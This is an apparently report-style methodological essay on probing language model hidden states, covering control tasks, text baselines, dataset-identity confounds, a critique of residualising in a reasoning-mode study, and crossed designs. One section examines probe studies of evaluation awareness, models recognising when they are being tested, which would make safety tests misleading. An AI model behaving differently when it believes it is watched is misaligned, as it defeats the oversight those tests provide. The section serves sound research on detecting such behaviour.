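When the number of prompts *p* is no larger than the number of dimensions *N*, a flat boundary can fit all 2ᵖ possible labellings. When *p* is twice *N*, it can fit exactly half of them, and the share falls quickly as *p* grows further. In 5,120 dimensions, a flat boundary can fit half of all labellings of 10,240 prompts, but fewer than one in a trillion labellings of 11,000 prompts.

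Real hidden states are less random than this, but Gao and colleagues report that a flat boundary can often separate labelled ones almost perfectly. But on unseen examples from one of their datasets, their probes were only about 72% to 75% accurate at the best layer, depending on the model.

Researchers can also make arbitrary labels harder to fit by reducing the number of dimensions. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes to detect whether a sentence expresses a concept such as ambition. They had about 8,300 training sentences for ambition and hidden states with 4,096 entries, so a flat boundary could fit about 12% of all random labellings if the points were in general position. Their probes still achieved good accuracy with fewer than 80 dimensions, where a flat boundary could fit practically none of those labellings.

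### Held-out data and control tasks

Testing a probe on held-out data shows whether it has only memorised individual examples. If labels are assigned by coin toss, a probe that fits them perfectly in training will still score only about 50% on new prompts.

The difficulty of this test depends on how the data are split into training and test sets. If both sets contain rewordings of the same instruction, as they appear to in the study by Bigoulaeva and colleagues, a probe could succeed by detecting a word such as "antonym". In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem for much of their data by writing requests in groups of eight that share a scenario and keeping each group entirely in one set.

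Even with a good split, the same words appear in both training and test sentences, so memorising words can help a probe on new sentences. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much it helps. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, using 45 tags.

For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag in every sentence. If "dog" was given the tag for a past-tense verb, it had that tag everywhere. The tags had nothing to do with grammar, so a probe could predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

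| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real tags, the large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one. But it learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised a lot, so linearity alone does not prevent memorisation.

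A control task has to preserve any shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, states from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the success labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in ROC-AUC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their scores.

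How much selectivity shows about a representation depends heavily on how researchers assign the random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". But if researchers toss a coin for each prompt, a control probe will score about 50% on new prompts, however it works. Selectivity is then just the real probe's accuracy minus 50 points, and adds nothing to the held-out test.

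If each benchmark uses a single layout, a control task for the baker and umbrella prompts could not show whether the probe detected layout or reasoning. The obvious control is to assign the two labels to the two layouts at random. This either reproduces the real labels or swaps them, so the control would be exactly as easy as the real task.

### Untrained models and text-only baselines

Some information is available in hidden states before a model has learned anything from context. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe on its output reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for ELMo's two trained layers. Most of the accuracy therefore did not depend on what those layers had learned.

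The untrained network's selectivity was lower, at 20.6 compared with 26.0 and 31.4 for the trained layers, which suggests that its probe relied more on recognising words. The untrained network also did worse on the harder task of finding which other word in the sentence each word depends on, reaching 79.9% compared with 89.7% and 84.5%.

An untrained model would probably separate the baker and umbrella prompts too, because numbers and words have different vectors even when those vectors are random. If it separated them as well as the trained model does, the separation would not be evidence that training had organised anything.

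Choo and colleagues asked whether a model's hidden states show what a request requires before the model writes anything. They gave each request three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, for example by making a booking. The labels combine into eight classes.

Each label had its own linear probe, trained on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt for 1,600 requests. Three text classifiers were trained on the same requests. The first, a bag-of-words classifier, uses only which words and pairs of words occur. The second also uses short strings of letters. The third uses sentence embeddings from E5, a much smaller language model. The table gives the percentage of requests for which all three labels were correct. Guessing would give 12.5% on the main test of 920 requests.

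| Classifier | Main test (%) | Misleading requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| Bag-of-words | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Words and letter strings | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 84.1 | 37.3 |

Bag-of-words achieves almost nine tenths of the probe's improvement over guessing. The probe's score of 94.0% is therefore weaker evidence that the model represents an abstract set of requirements than it would seem without the baselines.

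The second column covers 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. One asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists. The title suggests that the model needs to look up live inventory, but the request already gives the number. On these requests, the probe's lead over the best text classifier grew from 8 points to 22, and probes on three other models had similar leads.

The remaining gap suggests that, given the same training data, some information about the request is easier to extract from Llama's hidden states than from the text with these classifiers. The information is still in the text, since Llama computes its hidden states from the text alone, so a stronger text classifier might close part of the gap.

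The probe also lost about 34 points on the misleading requests, so it probably relied partly on the same cues. When the wording obscured whether a request changes something in the world, the probe was still 97.3% accurate on that label. It was only 72.7% accurate on outside information and 67.1% accurate on processing when the wording obscured those labels.

The baselines also weaken Choo and colleagues' conclusion that the label information is "structured but silent", meaning that the probe can extract it but the model's answers do not reliably reflect it. When they asked Llama to classify the main test requests, with four examples in the prompt, it got all three labels right only 68.0% of the time. But a bag-of-words classifier with no access to the model beat Llama's answers by 15 points. The classifier had 1,600 labelled examples instead of four, which could explain much of the probe's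 advantage too. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might give different results.

### Transfer to other datasets

A probe can pass all these tests and still depend on something peculiar to the dataset, so researchers also test it on another dataset without retraining. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, probes transferred well to the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond and the competition problems in MATH-500. ROC-AUC reached 0.959 for an operation the paper calls extraction and 0.936 for one it calls direct mapping.

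These results make it unlikely that the probes depended only on features of the training questions, but the probes could still rely on wording that the datasets share. If a model begins most extraction steps with a phrase like "we are given that", the phrase will also appear in extraction steps in the new dataset.

Probes can also fail to transfer to new data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes trained to detect malicious requests lost much of their accuracy on data from other sources. That data formed separate clusters in a PCA plot.

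### What a well-controlled probe establishes

If a probe passes all these controls, it shows that weighted sums of the hidden state's entries can carry information about the label. A transformer layer begins by rescaling the hidden state and computing many such sums, so later layers could use this information, though the probe does not show that they do.

A linear probe also does not show that the hidden states form clusters, since it can divide evenly spread points, as *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) notes.

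A probe's accuracy also doesn't show how strong the groups are. In the example that illustrated the impostor theorem of Bergam and colleagues, extra coordinates changed the distances from 1 and 2 to 10 and 10.149. A probe could classify new points perfectly in both versions by putting its weight on the direction along which the groups differ and giving no weight to the extra coordinates.

Even an accurate probe may be detecting something other than what its labels name. For example, *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) attributes a probe's perfect separation of deduction, induction and abduction to task format.

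### How simple a probe should be

Researchers disagree about whether probes need to be linear, or even simple. The argument for simple probes is that a powerful one can work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang point out that if hidden states preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) adds that a linear probe tests a stronger claim, because the information must be linearly separable as well as present.

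Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue the opposite. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a label *T* and a hidden state *R*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. A probe's expected loss on new examples cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a more accurate probe gives a closer estimate of it. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex. Pimentel and colleagues also object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorisation is part of knowing a language.

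They accept an awkward consequence of their argument. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, someone could in principle recover each sentence from its hidden states. The hidden states then contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does, so we would learn about the language rather than the model from a perfect probe.

Comparing a language model's hidden states with a baseline that ignores context measures how much the hidden states add. In one test on English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The hidden states of the language model BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits, and fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, reduced it to 0.39. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested.

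Although the two sides differ in theory, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that the control methods of both papers are equivalent apart from irrelevant terms, and found that they usually favour the same probes. But control tasks can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that adds trained vectors to a language model's input instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks rest on the assumption that the language model cannot help to learn the random tags, but here it may have done so.

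Other papers try to avoid choosing a single level of probe complexity. *Pareto Probing* (2020) treats accuracy and complexity as a trade-off. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly the labels can be described given the hidden states, so a probe that needs more effort to reach the same accuracy scores worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) accepts that a complex probe with unlimited data reveals nothing useful about the hidden states, but proposes measuring the task's complexity instead of the probe's.

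The case for simple probes seems stronger when the claim is about how a model organises its reasoning. A large network could recover the baker question from the hidden states and work out the number of rolls itself, so its success would not show that the language model had worked it out. This concern applies less strongly to the two-layer transformer that Du and colleagues used to predict correct answers, though it too may have done some of the computation.

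However, a linear probe would miss arrangements like the four corners of the square, so it makes sense to train a small nonlinear probe as well. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for small models trained on simple formal tasks. In one transformer, the linear probe scored 0.961 and the nonlinear probe 0.969, so the choice of probe made little difference there.

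## Why separation by dataset need not be separation by reasoning

Suppose the baker and umbrella prompts lie apart in the original space and form real clusters, and a linear probe sorts new prompts almost perfectly. To conclude that the model reasons about them in two different ways, the researcher still needs the third premise, Reasoning, that the clusters track how the model reasons and not some other difference between the benchmarks. Benchmarks usually differ in many other ways.

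### What else differs between benchmarks

Different people write benchmarks for different purposes, and their choices can affect a model's hidden states whether or not the model reasons differently.

- The answer format can differ. The baker question asks for a number and the umbrella question for a choice from a list.
- Multiple-choice benchmarks can offer different numbers of options, which changes the layout of the prompt and the odds of guessing correctly.
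- Length varies, since some benchmarks give a long passage before each question and others ask a single sentence.
- Each benchmark has its own vocabulary, including favourite names and stock phrases such as "which of the following".
- Topics differ, for example between school science and everyday life.
- Some benchmarks are harder. Hidden states can carry information about whether an answer will be correct, as Du and colleagues found, so hard and easy questions may lie apart.
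- The template, meaning the fixed text around each question, may differ in its headings, line breaks and instructions.

These are all part of source identity, and they usually vary together. A researcher who puts every question into the same template removes only one of the seven differences.

### How easy it is to identify a dataset

Computer vision researchers ran into this problem long before anyone plotted the hidden states of large language models. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of 12 collections and trained a linear classifier to name the collection. It classified 39% of new images correctly, compared with 8% for guessing. Because the collections had different subjects, Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only pictures of cars, cropped from five collections. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with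 20% for guessing. One collection mostly showed cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

Later collections were far larger and more varied, but no harder to tell apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a neural network to identify which of three huge web collections an image came from. It was right for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers, who could look through as many labelled examples as they liked, averaged 45.4%. People are therefore poor judges of whether a classifier can tell two datasets apart.

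One of their tests closely resembles probing a language model. They took a network trained without labels on a different image collection, froze it, and trained only a linear classifier on its output. The classifier identified the right collection 76.2% of the time, although nobody had trained the network to distinguish the collections. As a control, they drew three "datasets" at random from a single collection. Networks could memorise small training sets of this kind, but their accuracy on new images was about 33%, or chance, so the high scores on the real collections depended on actual differences between them.

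Researchers disagree about what those differences are. Liu and He blurred the images and added noise, found that accuracy stayed fairly high, and concluded that low-level traces were not the main cause. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, reply that the collections contain images of different original sizes, and that resizing them leaves traces that survive blurring and noise. Their classifiers did well even on computer-generated images with no meaningful content. When they clustered real images by content, the clusters matched the collections only slightly better than chance.

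The result with artificial images is strong evidence that resizing traces can be enough for a classifier to identify a dataset. The clustering result is less convincing, because K-means groups images by their largest differences, such as those between dogs and beaches, and could easily miss a small but consistent difference in content. Which explanation is right matters little for hidden states, because a classifier can identify a dataset from its content or from traces of how someone prepared it, and neither is a difference in reasoning.

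The same is true of text. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) trained a small transformer to identify which dataset a passage came from. Although the datasets, such as C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, all consist of filtered web text, the transformer was consistently accurate on unseen passages and did much better than people. Two reasoning benchmarks usually differ from each other far more than two of these datasets do.

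Language models also group texts by source without being trained to. In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran and software manuals. They averaged each sentence's final-layer hidden states, reduced the averages with PCA, and fitted a mixture of five Gaussians without using the source labels. For the language model BERT, the groups had a purity of 87.66%. The minimum possible with five equal sources is 20%. A PCA plot coloured by source showed the groups clearly, with some overlap.

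GPT-2, which is closer to the models in this report, had a purity of 70.3% after PCA but only 37.8% without it, so its grouping was much less robust. Word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, reached 53.65% after PCA, so vocabulary alone accounts for a good part of the grouping.

The pattern of misplaced sentences suggests that the models grouped text by topic and surface features. A subtitle about the International Criminal Court was placed in the law group, and a phrase about viruses from a legal text was placed in the medical group. Of the 597 sentences wrongly placed in the software group, 340 contained numbers. Grouping of this kind can produce well-separated plots even when no sentence sets a problem to solve.

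### Three benchmarks for three kinds of reasoning

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues tested what this means for claims about reasoning. They chose one benchmark to stand for each of three classical kinds of reasoning. Deduction draws a conclusion that must follow from the premises, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation of observations. They gave 250 items from each benchmark to Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers.

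| | LogiQA 2.0 | ARC-Challenge | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reasoning | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
| Material | Passage and logical question | Science question | Two observations and possible explanations |
| Options | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B's accuracy | 73.2% | 93.6% | 91.2% |

All the prompts used one template and ended with the same words, so the last token, where the researchers recorded the hidden state, was the same for every benchmark. This was a sensible precaution, but the prompts still differed. Some listed four options and others two, and prompts for ARC questions left out the context when it only repeated the question.

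A linear probe trained to classify the type of reasoning was close to chance in the early layers and reached 100% cross-validated accuracy at layer 32. A UMAP plot of that layer showed three clearly separated groups. The estimated intrinsic dimension of the states was 20.6 for deduction, 28.5 for induction and 33.6 for abduction. Someone who saw only these results could easily conclude that the model has three reasoning modes.

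Sahoo and colleagues instead looked for another explanation for the separation. A probe trained to identify the benchmark also scored 100%, which was inevitable because the labels "deduction" and "from LogiQA" applied to the same 250 items. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, a probe could still separate them almost perfectly. As with Torralba and Efros's cars, matching the datasets on one property did not make them indistinguishable.

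In their main test, they predicted the hidden states from the item's source, its number of options and the length of the model's response, then analysed what was left over. This is called residualising, and the three predictors are nuisance variables. The probe's accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5% on the leftover vectors, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that the separation was "entirely driven by format confounds".

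This conclusion doesn't follow, because the probe would have fallen to chance even if Qwen3-14B had three distinct ways of reasoning and represented each of them perfectly.

### Why removing the source guarantees chance accuracy

Let *h*ᵢ be the hidden state for item *i*. If a regression knows only which source an item came from, its best prediction is the average hidden state for that source, *μ*ₖ for source *k*. The residual is

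*r*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ − *μ*ₖ

so the residuals for each source average exactly zero. Adding the number of options changes nothing, because the source already determines it. Adding response length changes the individual residuals but not their averages, since least squares always leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every variable in the regression, including the source.

Now train a probe on the residuals. For three classes, logistic regression gives each class *k* its own weights *w*ₖ and constant *b*ₖ, and computes the probability

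*p*ₖ(*r*) = exp(*w*ₖ·*r* + *b*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ·*r* + *b*ⱼ)

The loss is the average of −log *p* for the correct class. Let *y*ᵢₖ be 1 if item *i* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the loss, which shows how changing the weights would change it, is

∂Loss/∂*w*ₖ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*p*ₖ(*r*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢₖ) *r*ᵢ

When all the weights are zero, the probe ignores the hidden state and gives every item the same probability *π*ₖ of belonging to class *k*. The gradient then splits into two averages:

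∂Loss/∂*w*ₖ = *π*ₖ × (average of all residuals) − (*n*ₖ/*n*) × (average of the residuals in class *k*)

Here *n*ₖ is the number of items in class *k*. Because the classes are the sources, both averages are zero, and so is the gradient. If the classes are the same size, setting the constants equal makes the gradient with respect to them zero as well.

The logistic loss is convex, so every local minimum is global and no other weights can do better. The usual penalty on large weights is also smallest at zero. Training therefore produces a probe that gives each kind of reasoning a probability of one third whatever the residual is, and is right 33.3% of the time on balanced classes.

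This argument holds whatever the hidden states represent. Suppose one entry of Qwen's hidden state were 5 for deduction, 0 for induction and −5 for abduction, and the model used it to choose how to reason. The regression would predict that entry perfectly from the source, leaving a residual of 0 for all 750 items. The probe would score 33.3%, and the researchers would report that no geometry specific to reasoning remained.

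Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients and so does not fully remove each source's average. With 250 items per source and a penalty of 1, a common default, about 0.4% of the difference between the averages would remain. Their reported accuracy suggests that the probe could not use this remaining difference.

*LEACE* (2023) describes a method for erasing a concept from hidden states. It proves the general result that linear classifiers cannot improve on a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same average hidden state. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe trained to check such an erasure scores at chance "by construction" on the data used to fit the eraser, so the score is not evidence about new data.

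Residualising doesn't remove every difference between the groups either. It subtracts the same vector from every item in a group, which leaves the distances within the group unchanged, and the estimate of intrinsic dimension depends only on those distances. The values of 20.6, 28.5 and 33.6 would therefore be the same after source identity was removed. The paper attributes them to format, as it does the other differences, but its main test could not have shown this.

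### When the labels overlap only partly

Removing a confound is reasonable when the confound varies somewhat independently of the label. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict people's sex from brain scans without relying on brain size, which is greater in men on average. Regressing out brain size also removes any information about sex that is correlated with it. But some women have larger brains than some men, so the correlation between sex and brain size is imperfect, and a classifier may still find other differences between the scans.

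Snoek and colleagues also found that this method can push accuracy below chance if researchers run the regression once on the whole sample and then cross-validate the classifier. This could happen with the three benchmarks because the residuals for each source add up to zero over all 250 items. If the 200 training items average slightly to one side, the 50 test items must average four times as far to the other side, and the probe learns a direction that points the wrong way. In the brain data, fitting the regression separately within each training set solved the problem.

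He and colleagues calculated how the damage grows as two labels overlap. They studied chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung often appears with a chest tube, the usual treatment. In their data, the share of images with a collapsed lung was 0.88 among those with a tube and 0.11 among those without, so the difference, β, was 0.77.

Suppose a hospital erases the linear trace of the tube and then uses a linear score to detect collapsed lungs. Take one patient who has both the tube and the collapsed lung, and another who has neither. If the scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, and the erasure leaves the separation within each group unchanged, the score ranks such a pair correctly with probability

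Φ((1 − β)Δ / √2)

where Δ is the distance between sick and healthy patients with the same tube status, in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score that is right for 90% of pairs with the same tube status would be right for only about 62% of these mixed pairs. As β approaches 1, the figure falls to 50%, which is guessing.

β is exactly 1 for any two of Sahoo and colleagues' benchmarks. Every LogiQA item is labelled "deduction" and no item from another source is, so the type of reasoning never varies independently of the dataset and its effect cannot be measured separately.

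### Two results that were certain in advance

We would expect a probe to separate the benchmarks before residualising and to fail afterwards if Qwen3-14B had distinct reasoning modes, but also if it had none and its hidden states only reflected differences in wording and layout. The scores of 100% before and 33.5% after are therefore not evidence for or against such modes.

Despite this objection, Sahoo and colleagues are right that perfect probe accuracy and three clean groups in a plot are not evidence of reasoning modes when each mode comes from its own benchmark. The work on identifying datasets makes this hard to dispute. But they also claim that format explains the whole separation. This claim relies on counting source identity as a format feature, although source identity covers everything that distinguishes the benchmarks, including any difference in the reasoning they require.

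They also recommend residual analysis as a standard control. If researchers include source identity among the nuisance variables, any claim about reasoning from a study with one benchmark per kind of reasoning will fail this control, even if the claim is true.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that some ARC questions may need more than one type of reasoning, and argue that the probe's perfect accuracy despite this suggests that it detects the source of each question. They are probably right, because a probe that tracked reasoning should sometimes disagree with the benchmark's label, and this one never did. But they trained the probe to predict those labels, so training favoured whatever features identified the source most reliably. The probe didn't need information about reasoning, but the hidden states may still contain it.

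### The other evidence for a uniform strategy

Sahoo and colleagues report three further results, and all of them are weaker than the paper suggests.

The paper reports that a classifier given only the number of options identified the kind of reasoning 33.3% of the time. This is almost certainly a mistake. Questions with two options always come from αNLI, so the classifier can get all 250 of those right. Questions with four options come from LogiQA or ARC, and always guessing one of these gets another 250 right. The classifier should therefore have scored 500 out of 750, or 66.7%. The paper says its result confirms that the number of options is an easily exploitable feature. The claim is true, but a score of 33.3%, which is no better than chance, would be evidence against it.

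In another test, the researchers wrote a short description of each kind of reasoning and compared the model's written solutions with these descriptions. They used the model's last layer to convert both into vectors, then matched each solution to the most similar description. The match agreed with the intended kind of reasoning 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. They concluded that the model uses "a largely uniform strategy".

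By the researchers' own criterion, the result supports the opposite conclusion. They say in their methods that agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy to the task. If the figure covers all 750 solutions, it is about five standard errors above chance, which would almost never happen by luck. I would not conclude from this that the model adapts, because both the descriptions and the benchmarks differ in vocabulary. A solution to a logic puzzle may resemble a description containing the words "premises" and "syllogisms" simply because of its subject. The researchers acknowledge that a crude similarity measure could also miss large differences in strategy.

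The last test was steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states during generation. For a pair of reasoning modes, the researchers took the difference between the average hidden states, scaled it, and added it at layer 32 to every token position. They tested this on up to 15 questions that the model had answered wrongly. Steering with this vector corrected 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for twenty random vectors of the same size.

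To calculate a p-value, they counted how many random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. The reported value corresponds to five of the 20:

*p* = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

The random directions are a valuable control that many steering studies omit. Without them, correcting 40% of the errors might have seemed impressive. But the experiment is far too small to support the claim that the geometry has no causal role. With 15 questions, the difference between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one question. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the chosen direction had to beat all 20 to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

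Whether wrong answers become right is also an odd outcome to measure for this purpose. If a direction moved the model from deduction to abduction, there is no particular reason why a wrong answer should become right. It would be better to measure whether the model's way of reasoning changed. The paper's summary of the steering results describes the rates of such changes for chosen and random directions only as "comparable", without giving the numbers.

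### What the hidden states could have shown

The study is also limited because the researchers recorded the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its solution, and turned off Qwen's separate thinking mode. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) also uses only prompt tokens, to separate geometry that comes from the input from the effects of response length and correctness. This is a good reason to use them, but these states mainly reflect how the model has processed the question. If the model settles on an approach only once it starts writing, a probe on these states could not detect that approach, however well the researchers controlled for format.

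Treating response length as a nuisance variable is also questionable, because length depends partly on how the model reasons. Working through several rules, for example, may take more words than comparing two explanations. Removing everything associated with length could therefore remove some of the differences in reasoning that the researchers were looking for, even if they left source identity out of the regression.

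Sahoo and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They say in their limitations section that including the source in the regression may remove "genuine signal alongside format information". They suggest removing only the effects of the number of options and response length, and leave this analysis to future work.

Controlling for option count and response length would be more informative than the original test, because the result would not be certain in advance. LogiQA and ARC have the same number of options, so removing option count would not force their averages together. The probe had already separated these two benchmarks almost perfectly, so its accuracy would probably stay well above chance unless response length accounts for most of the difference. That result would refute the claim that option count and length explain everything. It would not be evidence of reasoning modes, since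 the benchmarks would still differ in vocabulary, topic and difficulty.

Format and reasoning may both explain the separation. A model could recognise the layout of an αNLI item (two observations followed by two candidate explanations) and respond by comparing the explanations. The hidden states would then separate by format, but the model would also reason differently, and removing the format would remove the cue it uses to choose its approach. To find out, researchers would have to put deductive problems into the αNLI layout and abductive problems into the LogiQA layout, then check whether the hidden states group by format or by reasoning.

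## Crossing reasoning with format and topic

In a crossed design, every level of one factor appears with every level of another. Using both the αNLI and LogiQA layouts for both kinds of problem would be one example. The researcher with the baker and umbrella questions could do something similar by ending half of the 200 arithmetic questions with five options, asking for an open answer in the other half, and splitting the 200 commonsense questions in the same way. This would give four groups of 100 prompts each.

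In the crossed data, each layout contains 100 questions of each kind, so the kind of question can't be predicted from a prompt's layout, as it could in the original data. If the hidden states reflect only layout, a probe for the kind of question will score about 50% on new prompts. Residualising on layout also becomes safe, because subtracting each layout's average doesn't remove the difference between the two kinds of question.

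Crossing removes only the confounds that the researcher crosses. The baker questions still contain more numbers than the umbrella questions, so a probe could score well without detecting anything about reasoning.

### Test questions and ordinary requests

A crossed design has already cast doubt on another claim based on probes, that models represent being tested. A model's ability to tell that someone is testing it is called evaluation awareness. It matters because safety tests would be misleading if a model behaved better in them than in ordinary use. In several studies, researchers trained linear probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' requests, and treated high accuracy as evidence for the claim. But benchmark questions also look different from ordinary requests.

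Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's source from its format for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt came from either an evaluation or ordinary use (deployment), and had either a benchmark or a casual format.

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
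| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the user requests. Devbunova therefore sampled requests to match the lengths of the benchmark questions, which left 1,076 examples of each. Devbunova trained one probe on these two cells alone, as in earlier studies, and another on all four. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation" at layer 24.

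| Training data | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | User requests | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four cells | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe labelled none of the original user requests "evaluation", but it gave that label to 94.5% of the rewritten ones. Formal language does not explain the difference, because the probe labelled almost none of the requests "evaluation" when Devbunova had them rewritten in an academic tone without a benchmark layout. The results were similar at the other layers reported, so the choice of layer does not explain them either.

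The 94.5% may not be an error rate, because the probe could have been right about the rewritten requests. People seldom send a chatbot a question with four lettered options unless they are testing it, so a model that represents being tested might well treat such a question as a test. But a probe that detects only layout would give the same result, so this possibility does not support the earlier studies.

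### Why training on all four cells is not enough

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned to recognise evaluation itself, because it labelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests "evaluation". The result is consistent with that, but the design crosses context with format and not with source. All of the deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts began as ShareGPT requests, so the probe could have learned to recognise the source instead.

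The probe could therefore have succeeded by recognising which source each prompt came from. Among the casual prompts, it only had to distinguish MuTual from ShareGPT. Among the benchmark-style prompts, it could have detected traces of DeepSeek-V3, the language model that rewrote the user requests. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so the test could not rule this out.

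The perfect score on MuTual is a reason for doubt. Devbunova used only the first line of each dialogue and acknowledges that this only approximates the original task. An opening line alone contains little to suggest a test. The lines were also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the main contrast.

The second probe's task is also geometrically easy. If the four cells form tight groups whose centres do not all lie in one plane, a flat boundary can separate any two groups from the other two, even if the paired groups have nothing in common. A useful control would train a probe on a meaningless pairing, with benchmark questions and user requests on one side and MuTual lines and rewritten requests on the other. If that probe did equally well, success on the real pairing would not be evidence that the two evaluation cells share anything.

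A better design would rewrite benchmark questions as casual requests and casual requests as benchmark questions. The same language model should also reword the prompts that are already in the right format, so that traces of its rewording appear in every condition. The test should use benchmarks and collections of requests that were not in the probe's training data.

The problem persists in later work. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether prompts came from evaluations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a ROC-AUC of 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. On Devbunova's four cells its score fell to 0.491, slightly worse than guessing, and the best model reached only 0.622. Among benchmark-format prompts, the Llama model correctly classified over 90% of those from evaluations but almost none of those from deployment, so it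 seems to have judged mainly by format.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. This avoided training the probe on a difference between datasets, but they tested it on user requests from one dataset and questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The ROC-AUC was above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models. However, the two datasets differ in much more than whether someone is testing the model.

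### A crossed design for reasoning

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether hidden states distinguish deduction, induction and abduction. The researcher picks five topics, such as cooking and weather, and writes ten problems for each kind of reasoning on each topic, making 150 problems. The researcher then puts each problem into four templates, for example a list of options, an open question, a dialogue and a set of numbered statements, making 600 prompts.

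Every template now contains the same 150 problems, and every topic contains all three kinds of reasoning equally often. A probe therefore can't infer which kind of reasoning a prompt requires from the template alone or the topic alone.

A random split into training and test prompts would again make the test too easy, because the test set would contain reworded versions of the training problems. Keeping all four versions of a problem on the same side of the split would prevent this, but the probe could still learn cues that work only within a topic or template. If the deductive cooking problems happen to mention recipes more often than other cooking problems, the word "recipe" will help the probe classify new cooking problems too.

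The researcher should therefore hold out a whole template and a whole topic at once. For example, they could train the probe on three templates and four topics (360 prompts) and test it on the 30 prompts that combine the remaining template with the remaining topic. They would leave the other 210 prompts out of this round because each shares either a template or a topic with the test set. Repeating this for all 20 combinations tests every prompt exactly once.

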